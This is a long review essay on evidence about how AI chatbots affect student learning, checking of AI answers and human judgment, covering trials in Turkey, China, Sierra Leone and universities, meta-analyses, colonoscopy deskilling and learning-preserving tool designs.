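Easy access probably matters more in the sunscreen study, where ChatGPT spared students the work of finding and comparing sources. Its answers may also have been easier to read than the websites, so the study can't separate the effects of easy access and easy reading. Melumad and Yun couldn't separate them either, even when they kept the facts the same.

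A single experiment could vary both how clearly the AI explains Trio and whether people write the program themselves, so that the two effects could be measured separately. Based on the evidence so far, writing the program should make more difference than reading a clearer explanation.

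## What happens to learning in real courses?

Students in a real course have weeks of lessons, a teacher who may notice when they fall behind, and exams that count. They can also use AI at home, where nobody is watching. Researchers have found large losses in learning in some courses, gains in others, and no difference in several more. Students mostly learned less where they used AI to get answers, although this doesn't explain every result.

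### A chatbot that gave answers and one that gave hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT and solved problems on request. The other had instructions designed to protect learning and gave hints. Some students had no AI. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students practised problems and then took an exam without AI.

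| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the grades of students without AI. If those students had averaged 30 out of 100 on both parts, the chatbot users would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and then did worse without it. The hints removed most of the harm, but students who got them still learned no more than students without AI, even though their practice grades were more than twice as high.

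Students didn't notice this. PsyPost reports that those with the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as students without AI, and those with hints thought they had done better. The software developers who learned Trio with AI were more realistic and reported learning less than the group without it.

The exam came right after practice, so it measured performance more than lasting learning. Still, students in both AI groups read text written by GPT-4, so the comparison suggests that reading fluent AI text is not enough to lower scores.

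### Thirty months in Chinese schools

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied what students do when they choose their own AI tools. In June 2025, the education bureau of a county in central China asked students in grades 7 to 12 when they had first used generative AI. The researchers matched the answers of 26,811 students to their homework records and exam scores, some of which went back to September 2022. By the time of the survey, about 80 per cent had used AI.

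After about six months of using AI, students spent 45 minutes on a typical homework assignment instead of 64, and their homework scores were 18 per cent higher. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower.

The researchers set the average score of students who hadn't yet used AI at 100, so a fall of 20 per cent means a fifth of that average, or 14 marks if the average mark were 70. The 20 per cent fall equals 1.4 standard deviations, which would take an average student down to about the 8th percentile. It is so large in standard deviations partly because the researchers averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects, and students differ less in these averages than in any one subject. In maths alone, scores fell by 22 per cent, or 0.84 standard deviations, which would take an average student to about the 20th percentile.

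Nobody assigned students to use AI, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change in scores among students who started using AI) − (change over the same months among students who never did)

This comparison removes fixed differences between the groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a harder exam. It is accurate only if the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI. Before the AI users started using it, their average scores were within about 0.2 per cent of the other students' and followed the same trend. Scores also fell by about 23 per cent on county-wide exams, where students at different schools answered the same questions.

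The main weakness is that something else may have both led students to start using AI and lowered their scores. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who move away for work. But to produce an average fall of 20 per cent, such events would have to affect most new users at about the time they started. Only five students who weren't using AI had a fall that large over six months, so these events may have exaggerated the effect but are unlikely to explain most of it. Another weakness is that students reported their own starting dates, sometimes years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they did.

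The evidence from entrance exams is weaker. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 per cent lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower on the college one. The researchers had no series of earlier entrance-exam scores, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had previously followed the same trend. The two-year figures also come from a small group of early users, because few students in the county used AI before 2024. Across all users, including recent ones, scores on both exams were about 7 per cent lower.

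### Students who rushed and students who kept working

Students without AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on a homework assignment. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished in less time. They got high homework scores and very low exam scores, as you would expect if the AI did the homework.

Other AI users spent 50 to 65 minutes. They scored about as well on exams as students without AI who spent as long, and they scored higher on homework, which suggests that they did use AI for homework. Their exam scores before they used AI were about average, so they weren't simply the strongest students.

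Students chose how long to work, so this contrast doesn't prove that working longer protected them. Those who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI. Requiring students to spend more time with a chatbot might not help if they spend it copying answers.

The time saved also seems too small to explain the whole loss. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI users spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, or 5 to 6 per cent of their study time. Homework may matter more than its share of study time because it makes students retrieve and apply what they have read. The researchers also suggest that students handed other schoolwork to AI, and that they learned less in class because they had practised less. They didn't test these explanations separately.

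Good homework used to be a sign that a student was learning. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher scores tended to do worse on exams. Teachers and parents who look at homework may therefore not notice when a student is learning little. Employers had a similar problem when they could no longer judge workers by a well-tailored proposal.

Students may also not notice that they are learning less. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports the researchers' suggestion that AI gives students a deceptive sense of fluency by making tasks feel effortless. That fits the Turkish students' views, but the Chinese data cover scores and homework times, not how much students thought they had learned.

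### Trials that found gains or no difference

In Sierra Leone, teachers decided when and how students used AI. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's chatbot Gemini, in half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked through it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed it. About 76 per cent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and 2 per cent gave direct solutions. Students looked for direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations.

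On a later maths test without AI, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were stronger at the start gained more. The trial doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because the Gemini classes also got devices, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson format. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also notes that the main analysis covers only 1,423 of the 1,763 students who enrolled.

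University instructors had even more control in a trial by Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial involved about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, including coaches that asked questions, extra practice for exams, and role-play with simulated clients or managers. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later.

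Students in classes with the AI tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams taken without AI, which were mostly supervised and on paper. Students' course ratings and recorded participation did not detectably change. Li and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That may be right, but the trial was too small to show which tools worked, and instructors who agree to build AI tools may be unusually keen teachers.

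In 2025, Kestin and colleagues reported a similar benefit among first-year physics students at Harvard. They compared active classes with an AI tutor designed on teaching principles. Strömberg and colleagues report that students in the study learned more with the tutor, in less time. Active classes are a demanding comparison, because Deslauriers and colleagues had found that Harvard physics students learned more from them than from lectures. But Kestin and colleagues tested short-term learning with a specialised tool and highly motivated students.

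Students can use an AI tutor to get answers even when it is built into a course. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations from four courses. Where AI was optional, students used it mainly around deadlines, with 59 per cent of a semester's use in a single exam week. Where AI was part of the course, they often pasted in assignment questions to get solutions.

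*Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, by an economics instructor writing as rojasc, compares two sections of the same course that the instructor taught for a semester, one with AI allowed and one with it banned. Students allowed to use AI did no better on supervised exams or in final grades, but they felt more efficient and more confident. With only two sections, other differences between the groups could have hidden a gain or a loss from AI.

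### Why the average study reports a gain

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more favourable to AI than the studies from Turkey and China. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The calculator analogy*, describe four from 2025 that found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. There are several reasons not to take these averages at face value:

- **Short studies.** Most lasted only weeks and had no later test. In China, the loss was small in the first month and took about six months to reach its full size, so a short study would have missed most of it.
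- **AI during the test.** If Bastani and colleagues had measured only practice grades, they would have reported a 48 per cent gain from the ordinary chatbot. Calculators show the same problem. Voinea and colleagues report that students who practised with calculators improved consistently when they could also use them in the test, but gained very little when they couldn't.
- **Novelty.** Students may try harder with a new tool for a few weeks. In Sierra Leone, teachers said students rushed to class for the Gemini lessons, and nobody knows whether that would last for years.
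- **Weak comparison groups.** In a trial by Hou and colleagues, students who used AI with a guide to writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who reviewed lecture slides. Practice questions or a good textbook might also have beaten the slides.

Some of the studies are also poor. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only about 20 of which gave credible evidence of cause and effect. A meta-analysis can't repair flaws that most of its studies share, and it can add its own errors. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan reported that ChatGPT improved learning by 0.867 standard deviations. The journal later retracted the paper (404 Media, *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*). Critics found that the paper was inconsistent about how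 many studies it included, didn't weight them properly and overstated their effects (Plagiarism Today, *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*, 2026).

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, provides some evidence against the usual explanations for the positive averages. It found no significant difference in effects by study length or type of test. But an effect of study length would be hard to detect if nearly all the studies were short.

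*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 randomised trials of LLM learning aids, with 955 students in total. On average, the aids raised scores on theoretical knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). The researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because most of the trials had a high risk of bias.

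The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect. A nursing school considering such a tool also needs the prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new, similar setting will probably fall. Here it runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so the school could see a very large gain or a serious loss in its own course, even though the average effect is positive. If true effects follow a bell curve, these figures imply that roughly one new setting in five would have lower scores with AI.

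### Does it depend on who does the work?

The simplest explanation for the different results is that AI reduces learning only when students have it do their work for them. This explanation fits the larger studies fairly well.

| Course | Who controlled the use of AI | What students mostly did | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish maths, ordinary chatbot | Students, during class | Leaned on it for answers | 17% lower |
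| Turkish maths, hints | Students, but the tool held back answers | Solved problems with hints | About the same |
| Chinese secondary schools | Students | Finished homework unusually fast | 20% lower |
| Sierra Leone maths | Teachers | Worked through guiding questions in pairs | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Courses at 19 universities | Instructors | Usually had to attempt problems first | 0.32 standard deviations higher |

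*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, compared maths word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with graphing problems, which they can't easily give to one. After ChatGPT appeared, scores on supervised tests fell for word problems but not for graphing problems, according to FutureEd. A general decline in effort or teaching should have affected both. The result is what one would expect if students stopped practising the problems that AI could do for them, though something else, such as weaker reading, might have made word problems harder for them.

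Students who are good at managing their own learning also seem to benefit more from AI. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies, found an average gain of 0.86 standard deviations among these students and 0.28 among students who were weaker at managing their learning. Students who plan and check their own work may be less likely to let AI do the work for them.

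However, the explanation doesn't fit every result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Franco and colleagues gave some students unrestricted AI and others a guided version, then paid them for correct answers on an exam without AI. Neither group did detectably better or worse than students who had no AI, with effects of 0.04 standard deviations for unrestricted use and −0.12 for guided use. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions, so under this explanation they should have done worse. Hou and colleagues also found almost no effect, 0.09 standard deviations, when students used AI without guidance. Their comparison group had only slides to review, though, so there may have been little useful work for the AI to replace.

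*More polished, not necessarily more learned* (Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin, 2025) describes a Swedish course in which computer science students could write a report themselves, have an LLM revise their draft, or approve a report written by an LLM. The report was due the day before a supervised exam on the same topics. The three groups had similar exam scores, even though some students had left nearly all the writing to the LLM. Students chose their own group, and they could have prepared for the exam in other ways.

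Which work students hand over to AI also matters. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes in which AI improved later test scores, students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. Drafting may matter less than reading for a student who wants to understand how a zipper works, but more for one who is learning to write.

Having students do the work themselves also can't explain why some courses produced gains. The Turkish students who got hints did much of the work themselves but learned no more than students without AI. In Sierra Leone and the 19 universities, students may have learned more because AI gave them extra practice or feedback, or because their teachers planned better lessons around it.

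The explanation is also hard to disprove if researchers wait until they see low exam scores to decide that students handed over the work. A fair test would use chat logs or homework times to predict, before anyone marks the exam, which students will do worse. Better still, researchers could randomly assign some students to attempt each problem before seeing the AI's solution, and give the others the same solution straight away.

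## Do people check AI answers less, and does their own judgment suffer?

People report checking AI answers less when they trust the AI more, and experiments show that they often accept its mistakes. There is much less evidence that they reason worse on their own after months or years of using it. Checking an answer, rejecting it when it is wrong and reasoning well without AI are separate abilities, and a person can keep one while losing another. A student who checks a chatbot's account of zippers against two websites may still believe a mistake that all three share. An engineer might spot the mistake without checking anything. Someone who believes everything a chatbot tells her about zippers may still reason well about other subjects.

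### What workers say about checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks they had done with AI and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task and that they could do it without AI.

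Participants said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of the tasks, by which they mostly meant making sure the work was good enough. For example, a nurse compared a leaflet ChatGPT wrote for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. 114 people described comparing AI output with other sources or with what they already knew, but only 23 described checking the references the AI gave.

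The odds that someone reported critical thinking fell by half for each extra point of confidence in the AI and rose by about 30 per cent for each extra point of confidence in themselves. For example, if a worker had a 60 per cent chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, and nothing else changed, her chance would fall to about 43 per cent if she were one point more confident in the AI, or rise to about 66 per cent if she were one point more confident in herself.

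These correlations don't show that trusting AI makes people careless. People may be most confident in AI when they give it easy tasks, which need less checking. Checking could also affect confidence, since a worker who finds a mistake will probably trust the AI less. Lee and colleagues also didn't measure whether the AI's output was correct, so we don't know whether the people who skipped the checks missed any mistakes.

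Reports that thinking took less effort are also hard to interpret. Participants said this about evaluating ideas and checking quality in 55 per cent of the tasks where it applied, and about organising and summarising ideas in 79 per cent. Lee and colleagues point out that these participants may have thought just as critically with the AI's support, handed the thinking to the AI, or thought less critically overall. They may also have mistaken an easier task for easier critical thinking. In addition, people can't report skipping a check if they didn't notice that they skipped it.

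Some of the reasons people gave for not thinking critically had little to do with how easy the answer was to read. Forty-four said they lacked time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota. Fifty-eight said the AI's answers were hard to inspect, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. Telling these people to be more sceptical wouldn't give them the time or knowledge to check.

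### What students do when told to check

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with self-reports by recording what people look at. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes an experiment in which 96 students worked on a problem about after-sales rules for online shopping. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT, ordinary web search or both, and told everyone to check relevant claims. The students had 20 minutes for the problem and then 10 minutes for a similar one, with the same tools. An eye tracker measured how long they looked at information about sources, such as publishers' names, dates and links.

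| | ChatGPT only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Students who tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Time spent on both problems | 24 minutes | 29 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Average score on the second problem | 77 | 82 | 87 |

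The students who had only ChatGPT trusted their tool most and checked least. But they couldn't open outside websites, so they could only look for a second source by asking ChatGPT for one. This restriction may explain their low rate of checking better than unwillingness to check does. The scores also depended partly on the quality of students' sources, which put this group at a disadvantage.

The students who had both ChatGPT and web search provide better evidence about whether people are willing to check. They could have just accepted ChatGPT's answer, but they tried to check claims about as often as students who had only web search. So having a ready-made answer doesn't necessarily stop people from checking, at least when they've been told to check and can do so easily. The experiment doesn't show what students do when nobody asks them to check. It also doesn't show how well they reason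 without AI, because they kept their tools for the second problem.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people reject an AI's answer when it is wrong. They used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

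In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions, and followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

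A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. The "no AI" figures for this experiment come from one question that each person answered without the chatbot.

| Questions answered correctly | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
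|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where people use the AI but keep reasoning for themselves. However, their experiments measured whether people accepted wrong answers, which doesn't directly show whether people thought about those answers. A participant could have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, especially since the wrong answers were tempting.

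The 80 per cent figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, because it includes people who would have given the same wrong answer, such as 10 cents, without the chatbot. There must have been many of them, since people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The drop in correct answers, from 46 per cent without AI to 32 per cent when the AI was wrong, is a better measure of the harm.

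The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people who could use it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who couldn't. Their confidence wasn't reliably lower when the chatbot had made more mistakes. Some of the extra confidence was justified, but confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy. People with the chatbot answered about 51 per cent of the questions correctly, some five percentage points more than people without it, even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

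Rewards and feedback helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who had them rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for those who didn't. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Wrong answers lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points compared with working alone, more than the 12 points for other participants, because rewards and feedback had made them much better at solving the questions themselves.

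Shaw and Nave always combined rewards with feedback, so it isn't clear whether the rewards or the feedback helped. Feedback may have mattered more, because it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per question made people less accurate but had little effect on how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors. In some but not all experiments, so were people who scored lower on a short intelligence test. Shaw and Nave didn't vary how well the chatbot wrote. Its confident explanations may have helped persuade people, as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' study, but the results would look similar if people simply expected an AI to be good at arithmetic.

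### Does judgment get worse without the AI?

Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner on problems after about ten minutes with AI, but the effects of months of use are harder to study. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated how much they trusted AI and how routinely they used it for coursework. They also rated how much they reflected on their own understanding, wanted to know why things work, and questioned evidence and considered alternatives.

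Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported weaker thinking habits. For each standard deviation of extra use, reflection was 0.66 standard deviations lower, critical thinking was 0.41 lower, and the need for understanding was 0.21 lower. The paper's confidence interval for the need for understanding, 0.09 to 0.34, is probably missing its minus signs, since the estimate is negative.

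Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine AI use weakens students' thinking habits and so makes them rely on AI even more. But students answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the weaker habits came first. A student who never cared much why a formula works may use AI more for that reason. Students also described their own habits rather than taking a reasoning test. A student who now thinks of herself as unreflective because she uses AI so much may still reason as well as before when she has to.

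A study of doctors measured performance instead. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system writes no prose, so any harm it does to doctors' judgment can't come from fluent wording.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, doctors used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

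Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Such a decline would matter because doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients prevent more cancers.

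However, the study had no comparison group of centres that didn't introduce AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could have shown whether they were hurrying.

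The results with AI also raise doubts, because doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they had AI at all. If AI weakened their skills, the loss must have outweighed the help it gave them. A change in patients or workload could explain the lower rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it.

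Detection also fell more among the five female doctors (15 points) than among the 14 male doctors (3 points, which could be due to chance). A few doctors may therefore account for much of the decline. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and are unlikely to have lost their skills in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. A doctor who expects the system to mark growths might search the screen less actively when the system is off. In that case, a reminder to search actively might help more than retraining.

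Another observational study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no evidence that doctors lost skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Answering the question requires randomised trials in which some doctors use AI for months, others don't, and both groups then work without it.

The risk is still worth taking seriously. Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can leave people unprepared when they are most needed. If a machine handles the routine cases and people step in only for the exceptions, they lose the practice they need to handle those exceptions. With AI answers, the concern is that people lose this practice because the AI makes tasks easy to complete.

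### Could AI give scientists an illusion of understanding?

In a 2024 article in Nature, anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that even scientists, who check claims for a living, could fall for three illusions when they rely on AI. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because an AI can predict or explain it. They may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. And they may treat AI as objective, although it reflects the choices and perspectives behind its data and design.

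Messeri and Crockett worry that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. For example, if a model accurately predicts which patients will respond to a drug, a research team might feel that it understands the disease, even if nobody can say what distinguishes these patients. If most laboratories use similar models, they may also stop asking questions the models can't answer, and fewer people will use methods that could reveal a shared mistake.

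*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a 2026 commentary, argues that LLMs might be riskier than calculators because people use them for the harder work that calculators leave them free to do. A calculator also follows exact rules that anyone can look up, while an LLM may answer the same question differently each time. Non-experts may not notice when an LLM supports a plausible answer with false or invented evidence. The commentary also argues that thinking skills weaken without practice, though it acknowledges that the research on LLMs is new and preliminary.

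The commentary goes further and argues that LLMs can't think, because they contradict themselves without noticing. Such contradictions are a poor guide to how well current models reason, but the concern about understanding doesn't depend on this argument. A scientist could accept a flawless explanation from an LLM and know that a result is true without understanding why. She might then be unable to explain the result to a colleague or predict what would happen if the conditions changed.

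So far this is mainly an argument about what could happen. Studies show that students and the public can overrate their understanding after using AI, but they don't show how often scientists do so in their own fields. Scientists have more knowledge to check answers against, and their colleagues may challenge their conclusions. They also have good reasons to use tools they don't fully understand, just as a biologist can rely on a microscope without being able to derive its optics.

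### When it is reasonable not to check

The main reply to these concerns is that people can't check everything and shouldn't try. A patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's advice usually hasn't read the trials, and she would probably make worse decisions if she relied only on what she could verify herself. By the same reasoning, it can be sensible to accept answers from an AI that is usually right. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

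Whether to check depends on what checking costs and what it is likely to prevent. It is worthwhile when:

Chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

A decline in checking doesn't by itself show that people's judgment has got worse, because people should check AI less as it becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a ten-minute check would find 80 per cent of its errors, so that checking prevents an error in 4 per cent of cases. Checking then saves time on average only if an undetected error would waste more than 250 minutes, or about four hours. A student fixing a jacket can reasonably skip the check, but a nurse working out a dose can't. If the AI were wrong 20 per cent of the time, the threshold would fall to about an hour.

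Shaw and Nave's results support this reply more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. If people used the chatbot as they did in the first experiment, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the questions. With a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would answer about 67 per cent correctly, compared with 46 per cent on their own. They would still do worse on the questions it got wrong, but those would be only 10 per cent of the total.

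Reasonable trust requires some evidence of reliability. A patient has some evidence that her doctor is reliable, since doctors have to qualify and can lose their licence, and other doctors may notice their mistakes. An AI may have a good record on some subjects and a poor one on others, and its users often don't know which is which. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot had given them a wrong answer as when it had given them a right one. If everyone trusts the same AI and nobody checks it, people may also fail to notice when it becomes less reliable, so some people need to keep checking it for others to reasonably rely on it.

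Relying on an accurate source is also harder to justify for someone who is trying to learn. A pharmacology student who accepts the dose an AI suggests without working it out may not learn how to choose one for the next patient.

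## Can AI tools be designed so that people still do the useful work?

A chatbot could ask a pharmacology student to work out a dose before it shows her its answer. Researchers have tested several such designs, which get people to recall what they know, explain an answer, compare alternatives or look for mistakes. The evidence is strongest for trying a question before reading the answer and for testing oneself some days later. There is less evidence that redesigned tools help people reject an AI's wrong answers. Users also often skip the extra work when they can.

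### Recall: trying first and testing later

*How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool* (Giebl, 2023) describes experiments on whether people remember more if they think before they search. Giebl ran the experiments with Robert and Elizabeth Bjork and other colleagues, and they published them in 2021 and 2022.

In the 2021 study, 240 students read about basic programming and then got a problem they couldn't solve with what they had read. Half went straight to a mock Google search, which took everyone to the same page explaining the missing ideas, and had ten minutes to study it. The others had to spend at least four minutes on the problem first, which left them six minutes for the page. None of this second group solved the problem, but they scored 56 per cent on a later test of applying the ideas to new tasks, compared with 50 per cent for those who searched at once.

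The 2022 study used general-knowledge questions. Each participant tried to answer some of them before searching and looked up the others immediately.

| Correct on a test about ten minutes later | Tried first | Searched at once |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, students with some experience | 64% | 55% |
| Programming, students with no experience | 48% | 46% |
| Hard general-knowledge questions | 44% | 35% |
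| Easy general-knowledge questions | 86% | 88% |

Three more experiments with hard questions found gains of 7 or 8 points. Trying first added a few seconds to each question, which may explain a little of the gain. But in the programming study, trying first left students less time for reading, so extra study time can't explain the benefit there. The gain among students new to programming could be due to chance, and a first attempt may do little for someone who knows too little to make one.

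*Struggle First, Prompt Later* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) found a larger benefit with ChatGPT. Students on a statistics course worked on a problem that needed a method they hadn't yet learned. Those who answered questions about the problem before opening ChatGPT averaged 92 out of 100 on a test soon afterwards, while those who used ChatGPT immediately averaged 79. The analysis covers only 60 students, and it excludes anyone who left the initial questions blank. Only students in the group that tried first could be excluded this way, so that group may have lost some of its less motivated students. In a second study, questions that an AI adapted to each student's replies worked no better than a fixed list.

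These tests came too soon to show lasting learning. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026), Akgun and Toker followed 89 students for seven weeks. All of them first attempted questions with an AI and then studied the same material. The researchers randomly assigned them to three kinds of AI practice, with the same number and timing of sessions. Students whom the AI quizzed, with feedback and questions based on their earlier answers, averaged 78 out of 100 on the final test. Those who got a fixed quiz without feedback averaged 75, and those who asked the AI whatever they liked averaged 67.

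Only the difference between 78 and 67 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study therefore supports the combination of quizzing, feedback and adaptation but can't show how much each part contributes. Many earlier experiments without AI found that recalling material helps people remember it, so the quizzing probably accounts for some of the gain.

Students don't often choose to try answering a question before looking it up. In one of Giebl's experiments, 81 per cent said they normally look up an answer straight away, although 55 per cent thought that trying first was better for remembering it. In later experiments, about three-quarters said they would skip a search-engine feature that asked them to think before searching. In a separate survey, 63 per cent said they would skip it even after reading that it improves memory.

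The share of students who said they would skip the imagined feature fell to 49 per cent when it also gave the first letter of the answer. Hints didn't seem to remove the benefit of trying first. When students tried first with one, two or three letters to help them, they remembered 12 to 16 percentage points more of the hard answers than when they searched at once. But the survey asked what students would do, and they might skip the feature more often when they are in a hurry.

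### Explanation: putting the answer into one's own words

Eleftheriou and colleagues interviewed 16 students about what would help them think more while using AI, then built a system called Deep3. They randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students, to one of four chatbots:

- An ordinary chatbot gave a full answer straight away.
- A self-explanation chatbot gave an answer, asked the user to explain it in her own words, and corrected any misunderstanding.
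- A contrasting-views chatbot added counterarguments, tempting wrong alternatives and questions about them.
- A guided-hints chatbot held back the final answer and pointed the user towards the next step.

Each participant spent 6 to 8 minutes learning about an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, participants rated their own understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

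People who used the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. The self-explanation group rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. The statistical evidence that self-explanation remedies the illusion of understanding is weaker than these averages suggest.

The researchers compared each of the three redesigned chatbots with the ordinary one. Making three comparisons increases the probability that at least one will show a difference by chance, so they multiplied each p-value by three. By convention, a result counts as significant if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

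| Corrected p-value for scores, compared with the ordinary chatbot | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.073 | 0.097 |
| Contrasting views | 0.970 | 0.080 |
| Guided hints | 0.254 | 0.002 |

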